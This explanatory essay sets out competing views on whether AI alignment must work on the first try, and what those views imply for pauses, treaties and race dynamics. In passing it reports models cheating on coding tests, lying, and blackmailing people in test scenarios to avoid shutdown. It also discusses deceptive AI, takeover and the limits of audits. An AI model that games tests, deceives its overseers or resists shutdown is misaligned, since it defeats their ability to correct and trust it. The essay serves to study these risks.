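# AI governance if alignment must work the first time, and if it can be fixed by iteration

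## What the first-try and iterative views claim

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise unnoticed. The problem arises because developers don't write a modern AI system's aims into its code. They train a large neural network on text and then adjust its internal numbers, of which there can be trillions, so that behaviour they score highly becomes more common. Developers usually get the behaviour they want this way, but they learn much less about why the system behaves as it does, and therefore about what it will do when its circumstances change.

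People who hold the first-try view think alignment must already work the first time anyone runs an AI system that could permanently take power from humans, and that earlier practice on weaker systems does not ensure that it will. Others hold the iterative view, that developers can correct the failures they see in weaker systems and that the lessons carry over to stronger ones, as they do in most engineering.

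Both views concern what comes after the current frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The most advanced possibility is superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the danger could start earlier. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about AI at the level that *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away.

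### The first-try view

The best-known statement of the first-try view is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The argument depends on the idea of a "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that could permanently take power from humans if it were misaligned. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. The phrase does not mean the first general-purpose AI, since many general-purpose AIs already exist and humanity has survived them.

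Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than people often think. He believes alignment is possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. With unlimited retries, he thinks they would succeed without the textbook. He would also accept an imperfect system that performs one enormous, useful feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. But he says nobody is on course to meet even that standard on the first attempt with present methods.

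His reason is that a developer cannot run a lethally dangerous system, see whether it kills its operators, and use that error to retrain it. So all training and testing happen on systems too weak to kill their operators, and the good behaviour then has to hold in a stronger system with options the weaker ones never had.

Some problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky guesses that deliberate deception, in which an AI acts more aligned than it is to fool its programmers, falls somewhere near the middle of the order in which alignment problems appear. If so, about half of the problems first appear after the AI has begun to mislead the people looking for them. That fraction rests only on his guess, but the concern would remain if it were different. Researchers could try to provoke the late problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky says this helps only to the extent that they foresee all the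 dangerous problems, manage to produce them, and find fixes that still work outside the laboratory, which he thinks sounds "possibly kinda hard".

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the same case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Steven Adler's (2025) review quotes the book's central passage, about a gap between "before" and "after". The gap separates the period when the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist having its goals changed from the period when it can do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but "they need to work after the gap, on the first try."

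The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, makes the same argument with a human example. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of the country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. One might instead trick a weak AI into believing it has a real chance to seize power, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only AIs dumb enough to be fooled. They add that an AI that has built its own escape route and understands it in detail is in a different position from one that has merely been told about a route.

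### The comparison with space probes

The book's main analogy is the space probe. Engineers can test its parts on the ground, but nobody can reach it to repair it after launch. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026), a later restatement, examines the loss of Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA mission launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could use vacuum chambers, but none of that reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

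Yudkowsky argues that a mechanism for correcting a system from a distance is itself one of the things that has to work. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the lander's battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and Viking 1 never received another update. Plans to catch a misaligned AI early and switch it off, or to have several AIs police one another, face the same problem. Such a plan may be good, but its decisive test also comes when failure is fatal.

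The comparison makes AI look less risky than it is, for two reasons. NASA understood its valves far better than anyone understands the inner workings of a large language model. And, as Adler notes, a failed Mars landing means losing a few years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, after which NASA can try again.

The spacecraft analogy is weaker on how hard it is to succeed on the first try, which people sometimes do. A commenter under *The rocket alignment problem part 2* accepts the analogy and asks how much more it would cost to fly a much larger rocket correctly the first time, without testing anything similar in size. The commenter considers 10% more manageable, double a problem but nowhere near doom, and ten times as much a hard political problem. Yudkowsky would reject these options because he doubts that any multiple of current effort would make alignment work on the first try.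 *Irretrievability* gives his counter-example, a contagious virus that makes people young again. An aerospace engineer with all of NASA's procedures could not build one safely, because those procedures start from a design that should work according to existing science, and there is no such design for the virus. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI alignment is more like the large rocket or the virus, which facts about spacecraft will not settle.

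### The iterative view

The iterative view assumes that AI develops gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company used to think of AGI as a single moment when systems would jump from solving toy problems to world-changing ones, which people could only rehearse for. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

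Iteration works only if failures show up while they are still small and fixes last. The most detailed claim that both happened comes from *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Leike recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for getting results, and the first models trained this way behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

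Anthropic then measured its models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to get the tested model to misbehave and another judges the transcript. The first AI might, for instance, set up a scene in which the model will soon be shut down unless humans are harmed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned by this measure than the models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Some fixes were simple. For example, after Anthropic added training material aimed at blackmail and similar behavior, the rate of such behavior fell to essentially zero and had stayed there as of January 2026.

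The models may have scored well only because they recognised that they were being tested. Leike's team traced much of Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested to one dataset and removed that dataset. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If the good scores had come mostly from recognising tests, one would expect it to be more misaligned.

This evidence counts against the fear that scaling up reinforcement learning would quickly produce deceptive agents that nobody could correct. It does less to separate the two views, because on the first-try view, developers would also succeed at suppressing visible faults in models too weak to be dangerous. Leike acknowledges that this is alignment "on easy mode", on models whose work people can still read and understand, and that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved. He hopes to avoid facing that problem directly. Developers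 would align a model about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can check because it is in their own field, and that model would help align the next. He expects the path there to be a series of small improvements, with safeguards evolving alongside.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI also favors iteration, but with less confidence. Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, finds that more capable models have so far also been better aligned, but that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. He rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the research over to AI, and expects progress to take many rounds of experiment. He says the approach depends on the fact that models do not yet scheme or collude much, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. If that changed, it would be hard even to measure alignment, let alone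 improve it. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, similarly argues that the industry can observe today's failures and work on them, but needs better techniques before recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems.

### Irreversibility, transfer and warning shots

Much of the public argument mixes up three questions. Would some failure be irreversible? Do lessons from weaker systems still hold for a system whose failure would be irreversible? Will a visible, survivable failure (a "warning shot") come first?

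The exchange over OpenAI's 2025 statement is typical of the debate. OpenAI made a claim about learning, and MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) replied with a point about irreversibility. It argued that if superintelligence might well cause extinction, people should not build it and figure things out along the way. But OpenAI had not denied that some failures are final. As MIRI notes, OpenAI's page mentions a risk of "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

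In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates irreversibility from the rest of the first-try view. Every sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but people don't worry because poison is so unlikely. Irreversibility is frightening only when failure is also reasonably likely. People have got difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working in safer settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. As Carlsmith reads it, the core of the first-try view is that this approach will not work for AI, a further claim that needs its own defence.

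Carlsmith also asks what has to be true for a critical try to exist. In the usual story, a single AI could defeat all of humanity unaided. He thinks this may be avoidable if power stays spread out and defences keep improving. It is harder to avoid a situation in which many AIs could take over by acting together, since people will probably rely on some AIs to keep others in check. It is harder still to avoid one in which many AIs try to seize power within a short period without coordinating, perhaps because a war has made the moment favourable. So there may be several critical tries, and one could be under way without anyone knowing it at the time.

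The two camps' views on transfer, the degree to which safety lessons from weaker models still hold for stronger ones, are more similar than they sound. In 2022 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of sliding between "you have to get it right on the first critical try" and "you can't learn anything beforehand". Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, *Irretrievability*, rejects the second claim. NASA, for example, learned a great deal from earlier probes, but not enough. Several commenters on the essay concluded that the camps disagree about how much transfers, and that the essay gives no way to estimate it.

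Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose older criticism was being disputed in that discussion, replied with an iterative view that accepts that some failures would be irreversible. Marks says that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. That probability depends heavily on preparation with less capable AIs: doing alignment research on them, hardening the world's defences, and getting as much useful research out of them as possible. This process repeats as capabilities grow, until either a catastrophe happens or humans hand over to AIs that can manage the rest.

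In symbols, if *p*ₖ is the chance of catastrophe at level *k*, given survival up to then, the chance of coming through *n* levels is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

As an illustration, ten levels that each have a failure probability *p* of 1% leave about a 90% chance of survival, while a single level with a *p* of 95% leaves 5%. Each level allows only one attempt, so irreversibility is the same in both cases. The cases differ in how far earlier work can lower each *p*, which is the question of transfer.

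Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, holds parts of both views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers current models pretty well aligned, but argues that this is little evidence about the hard cases because developers have hardly encountered them. The misbehaving models of 2025 were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasons in plain view. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from heavy training on long-running real-world tasks, such as managing a company, where acquiring resources and power helps a model succeed. Almost two years later, he still considered this the most worrying threat, and one that developers had barely encountered.

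Hubinger's proposed remedy includes what he calls "one-shotting alignment", a training process that developers trust even though they cannot reliably check its result. They would come to trust it by first trying it on "model organisms", models that researchers have made misaligned on purpose. Yudkowsky describes a very similar laboratory exercise and expects it to fall short. The two agree about what would have to go right, but Hubinger thinks the approach is worth building a research programme on.

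A warning shot can be a failure that teaches engineers what to fix, or one that frightens a government into acting. The Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts, taught engineers what to fix because NASA could trace it to probable causes as specific as a worn wire near a leaking coolant line. The book's supplement *Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI developers cannot trace failures this way and instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This is a broadly fair description of the blackmail fix, but less so of how Leike's team found and removed the dataset, which looks like a small piece of real diagnosis.

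Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI disaster would alarm governments, and answer "maybe". They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and that an AI able to win outright has no reason to give warning. Any disaster people survive will probably come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions that such an event must meet, among them that it come early enough, be sudden, be visibly the work of AI, and turn people against further development instead of toward it. A pandemic begun with AI's help would be horrifying enough, but investigators might never establish the AI's part in it, and the natural response would be to want more AI for medicine. The post says it is quite plausible that no event will meet every condition. That would undermine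 any plan that depends on waiting for a scare, but Marks's position would mostly hold, since researchers can learn from laboratory failures that never alarm anyone else.

People now use both views to argue for policies. The first-try view motivates calls for a pause or a ban, as well as a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used in training. The iterative view motivates responsible scaling policies (rules that developers publish for themselves), if-then commitments to add a safeguard or stop when a stated danger appears, and laws that require developers to report on safety and incidents. Some who hold the iterative view also object that a pause would cut off the feedback they learn from. The 2026 proposals to slow development, or to build the means of halting it before deciding whether to halt, draw on both views.

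## How a belief about retries becomes a policy

Neither view is enough to justify a policy. Someone who thinks alignment must work the first time has no reason to support a pause (a temporary stop to the training or release of stronger models) if failure is as unlikely as poison in Carlsmith's bottle of water. A minister who holds the same view but puts the chance of failure at one in two may still decide to race if she is certain that a foreign rival will build the system next year whatever her country does, and believes her own engineers are more careful. Someone who trusts iteration can still want to slow down if new models arrive faster than developers can fix the old ones.

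To get from a belief about retries to a policy, people also need premises about at least five things: how likely failure is, what is lost by delaying, what rivals do in the meantime, whether anyone can enforce an agreement, and whether extra time makes AI safer. Advocates often leave some of these premises unstated, so two people who agree about retries can disagree about a pause without noticing why.

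### A worked example

A small model shows how much the extra premises matter. Its numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates.

A developer builds eleven generations of AI. The first has a 50% chance of a serious alignment failure, and each round of correction cuts that chance by a fifth, so generation *k* fails with probability

0.5 × 0.8^(*k* − 1).

The first ten generations of AI systems are weak, and only 1% of their failures are irrecoverable. The eleventh is the first critical try, where every failure is irrecoverable. The remaining assumption is how many of the lessons from the first ten still hold for the eleventh.

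| Lessons that transfer | Chance that generation 11 fails | Total risk of an irrecoverable failure |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 5.4% | about 7.5% |
| Five of the ten | 16% | about 18% |
| None | 50% | about 51% |

In each row, the early generations contribute only about two points of risk, and an observer would see the same steady fall in their failure rate, from 50% to under 7%. The improving audit scores that Leike reports at Anthropic are a record of this kind of improvement.

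Now suppose that all the lessons transfer, and that the developer can cut the eleventh generation's risk from 5.4% to 4% by delaying it to do more safety work. The delay also makes a careless rival, whose system would fail half the time, five percentage points more likely to arrive first. Replacing a 5.4% risk with a 50% risk in those 5% of cases adds about 2.2 points to the total risk. The safety work saves only 1.4 points, so if the developer delays alone, the total risk rises by a little under one point. If the rival agrees to wait as well, its chance of arriving first doesn't rise, and the delay lowers the total risk.

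The result is sensitive to the numbers. Delaying alone would be worthwhile if it gave the rival less than about three extra points, or if the rival's own chance of failure were below about 30%. A government that wants to slow its own companies therefore needs to know how close its rivals are and how careful they would be, and it can't infer either from its view about retries.

If no lessons transfer, the careful developer's eleventh generation also fails half the time, and a short pause gains nothing unless it produces new science. But falling behind the rival during the pause adds no risk either, because the rival is now no more dangerous than the developer. The usual safety argument for racing, that it is better for the careful side to be first, works only if being careful helps. If a pause did produce the missing science, it would help much more than before, because a cut in the same proportion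 would lower the risk of failure from 50% to about 37%, or nearly 13 points.

A policy can backfire in the same way in more detailed models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its example, a domestic ceiling on monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the chance of one somewhere in the world. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when both countries' systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

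### How races make developers careless

The worked example assumes a careless rival. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can create such carelessness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

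A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

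*s* = µ / (*en*),

or total safety when that figure is above 1.

With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. A larger µ also helps, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. The teams know the consequences and take these risks because each fears losing.

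When all teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model by letting luck influence who wins. Public knowledge then leads some rivals to relax because they learn that they are far apart, and others to cut corners because they learn that they are close. It makes the race more dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own capability, but only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

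In these models, each team chooses its precautions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can sustain pacing, in which they slow their capability gains to match safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can hold, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress favours pacing.

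In this model secrecy makes matters worse, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues give the opposite warning because each side in their model moves once, so knowing that a rival is close only increases the pressure. When each side can respond to the other's moves, openness lets both hold back without fear of a surprise.

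The race models support a joint slowdown better than they support either view about retries. They resemble the first-try view in that one disaster ends the game. But Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slower. Yudkowsky would reject that assumption, so a single, unhurried developer would be safe in their model but not necessarily in his view.

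### Reasons for restraint

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three things people need to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. In the worked example, safety progress determines how fast the failure rate falls, and capability restraint determines whether anyone can delay the eleventh generation. The example assumes perfect risk evaluation because everyone in it knows which generation is the critical one, but real developers may not know this.

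Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He argues for restraint on the grounds that making each new level of AI safe takes time, and that humanity may not survive without enough time to do it. Some opponents of restraint grant that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, and Carlsmith says their plan for those scenarios is, in effect, to die.

He also thinks people are too quick to treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if the other country gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Counting extinction as zero, rushing would then be the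 better choice only if you valued a shared future less than about 56% as much as one your own country dominates. This is a stag hunt, a game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so a government that loudly assumes its rival will race can help cause the rival to do so.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and a larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race. In Carlsmith's example it doesn't cancel out, because the chance of extinction depends on what each country does. Advocates may therefore need to convince a government both that the catastrophe would be terrible and that its own restraint would change the odds. A government that doesn't believe in the danger at all will race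 regardless, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

Whether a country is ahead or behind also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and notes that the leader may pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners.

Even during a perfectly enforced delay, people would go on dying of things that a safe superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how many years of life people alive today could lose this way. He assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%.

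Few advocates of a pause want superintelligence never to exist, so Bostrom's results on timing are more useful. The best delay in his model depends mainly on how fast the risk falls, and is usually months or a few years. A short wait is enough if the risk falls quickly, but if it falls very slowly, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching sooner is often better. The exception is an extreme risk that hardly falls at all, for which never launching is best in the model. So someone who thinks ordinary safety work won't transfer can't use this model to justify a brief pause, only to justify going ahead or stopping for good, depending on how high the risk is.

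Bostrom favours moving quickly until the dangerous system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once people can study the system itself. This assumes they can study it safely. On the first-try view, the finished system may already be able to deceive or escape the people studying it, in which case the pause would come too late.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis. The paper still angered other people who worry about AI risk, and Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in it "abhorrent". Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight and arrives at a longer delay. He puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks,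 delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy for at least the first few years. By the same arithmetic, the 1.4 points gained in the worked example would justify a joint delay of just under two years if only individual deaths count, or of fourteen years if only the survival of civilisation does.

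### What the extra time is for

These calculations assume that more time makes AI safer. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objects that advocates of slowing down never explain why a slower pace would lead to more care or better decisions. It makes one exception, for Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in human intelligence enhancement.

The complaint is fair against anyone who treats delay as good in itself, but Carlsmith would use the time mainly for alignment research. AI systems would do much of this research because human researchers are scarce and slow, so the slowdown must leave enough computing power and capable enough models for the research to continue. A ban on all work with advanced AI would provide time but remove his main way of using it.

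That proposal suits the iterative view. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people at current levels of intelligence can't solve the problem, so they would use the time to make some people smarter. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the technique and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the alignment work. Whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) might be faster. But he thinks the technology is still quite far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

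The two beliefs thus call for delays of different lengths and kinds. A few years with continued access to strong models could be very useful if lessons transfer. If they don't, people may achieve little in that time and would need a stop that lasts until a quite different approach is ready.

### Reasons against restraint

A longer stop is harder to enforce. Carlsmith thinks governments could control computing power fairly well, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres and on chips from a few suppliers. Better algorithms are much harder to detect. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Progress might slow during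 a pause because there would be less computing power for experiments, or speed up if AI did the research. His best guess is that a large coalition could prevent world-ending systems for at least a few years, but a pause lasting decades might fail.

Gan's model has a similar time limit for a different reason. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater who resumes work needs less and less time to reach the point where everyone stopped, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In his example, cooperation lasts for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. The inputs are illustrative, but the model gives a reason to think that an agreement that works at first may not work two years later.

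Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about ending a pause within one country. A company could give a neutral regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough in a given use. The regulator could then approve the next model without building any AI itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without making them. He is less hopeful about rival powers, because an international inspector would need to see the leading country's most valuable secrets, and that country would expect them to leak. The rivals could instead share everything, but then the leader would give up its advantage in algorithms. They could also agree to stop with no way to restart, which he regards as a serious flaw in a policy.

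Carlsmith's greatest concern is that restraint could concentrate power. The body that enforces a worldwide limit might become a single global AI project, or one country might use its military dominance to impose the limit on everyone else. Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Developing AI without restraint can concentrate power as well, and these worries count against some forms of restraint more than others. A company that drops out of the race by itself, for instance, doesn't centralise power, though it also does little to restrain the companies that stay in.

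Bostrom adds that a pause could backfire in several ways even if its aims are good. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programmes. And if chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, with no weaker systems in between to learn from. Losing those systems is especially serious on the iterative view, because developers would have used them to learn what to fix. It hardly matters to someone who thinks those lessons wouldn't transfer to stronger systems.

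Carlsmith still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI development. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, like a responsible scaling policy, to one long pause after which the race resumes as before. Such rules would let development continue when developers meet the required standard. He also opposes giving up technical safety work to campaign only for a ban, because he sees many plausible futures, with and without restraint, in which that work determines the outcome.

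### Planning without knowing how hard alignment is

All of this depends on how likely failure is, which nobody knows. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) therefore describes three scenarios and what the company would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient to align advanced AI, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption from automation and shifts in power. Anthropic says that its work would then matter less, and that it might turn to helping policymakers with those problems. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would then focus on finding safe ways to train powerful systems and sharing those methods with others. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control an AI that is broadly smarter than people, so nobody should build one.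 Anthropic would then try to prove this and raise the alarm. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might halt AI progress while everyone works on safety.

Anthropic's scenarios are ranked by how difficult alignment is, not by whether developers can retry. Yudkowsky's position, for instance, doesn't quite fit the pessimistic scenario, because he thinks unlimited retries would be enough. It is closer to the near-pessimistic one, for which Anthropic itself suggested a halt that lasts until stated safety conditions are met. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which scenario is real.

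Evidence may not settle this in time. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. The bottom row of the table above is an example, with ten generations of steady improvement followed by a coin toss. Anthropic says developers should therefore act as though they may be in a bad scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. It still chose to keep building frontier models, arguing that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level and that researchers need such systems to study them. That reasoning makes sense if what researchers learn from near-human systems also holds for stronger ones. Otherwise, the strategy brings the critical try closer while teaching developers little about how to survive it.

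### Three questions about any policy

Anyone judging a policy can start by asking which belief about retries it depends on, if any. Some policies make sense only if lessons transfer, some only if they don't, and others either way. People in both camps can also support the same rule for different reasons, as with some of the 2026 proposals to slow AI development.

Each policy also depends on other conditions. The pause by one developer in the worked example needs a rival who is far behind, fairly careful, or willing to wait too. A treaty needs inspectors who can detect cheating while there is still time to respond. A long halt needs a research plan that uses the extra time.

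The last question is whether the policy still makes sense if the belief behind it is false. A joint delay of a year or two, justified by the lessons developers expect to learn, would achieve little if those lessons didn't transfer, but it would also do little harm. Continuing to build stronger models in order to learn from them is riskier. If the lessons didn't transfer, the developer would reach the eleventh generation believing the chance of failure was about 5% when it was 50%. If ordinary engineering could have solved alignment, a permanent ban would deny people cures and protections they could have had safely, and might leave behind a powerful enforcement body.

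## Calls to pause or ban advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

The best-known calls to stop AI development have become far more ambitious. In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and send some violators to prison for up to 20 years. The people behind these calls disagree about how long development should stop, what should happen in the meantime, and whether alignment has to work the first time.

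### What each call asks for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. According to Business Insider, the first 1,125 signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to one. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. No leading lab announced a pause.

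Yudkowsky (2023) refused to sign the letter. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, to be lowered as algorithms improved. AI had taken more than 60 years to get this far, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. He thought countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre if necessary, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

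In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Andrea Miotti (2023), who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power and negotiating to create an international agency to enforce the limit. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, asks for a ban on superintelligence itself. The United States would prohibit it at home and recruit other countries, which would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it.

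The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which came out in October 2025, between Miotti's two proposals. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Miotti notes that the signatories ranged from Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

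| Call | What would stop | For how long | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time, with shared safety rules written by then |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs, worldwide | Indefinitely, perhaps 30 years or more | By implication, knowing how to make superhuman AI safe |
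| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Miotti, June 2026 | Development of superintelligence, worldwide | Indefinitely | Nothing stated |
| Sanders bill, the pause | Work on advanced AI in the United States | Until a new department is ready | Full staffing and clear rules |
| Sanders bill, the ban | Superintelligence in the United States | Permanently | Only a new law |

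### The Sanders bill

Sanders wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The Act would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence, which it defines as any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

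Sanders and Casar's first version of the ban, described in a summary released on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this already covered models on sale. The later wording allows more capable systems, though courts would still have to decide what counts as most tasks and which humans to compare the system with.

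The second part of the definition nearly describes the first critical try, but it covers only what a system can do, so an aligned superintelligence would be as illegal as a misaligned one. It is also hard to see how an official could establish that a system could destroy humanity without taking the risk the law is meant to prevent.

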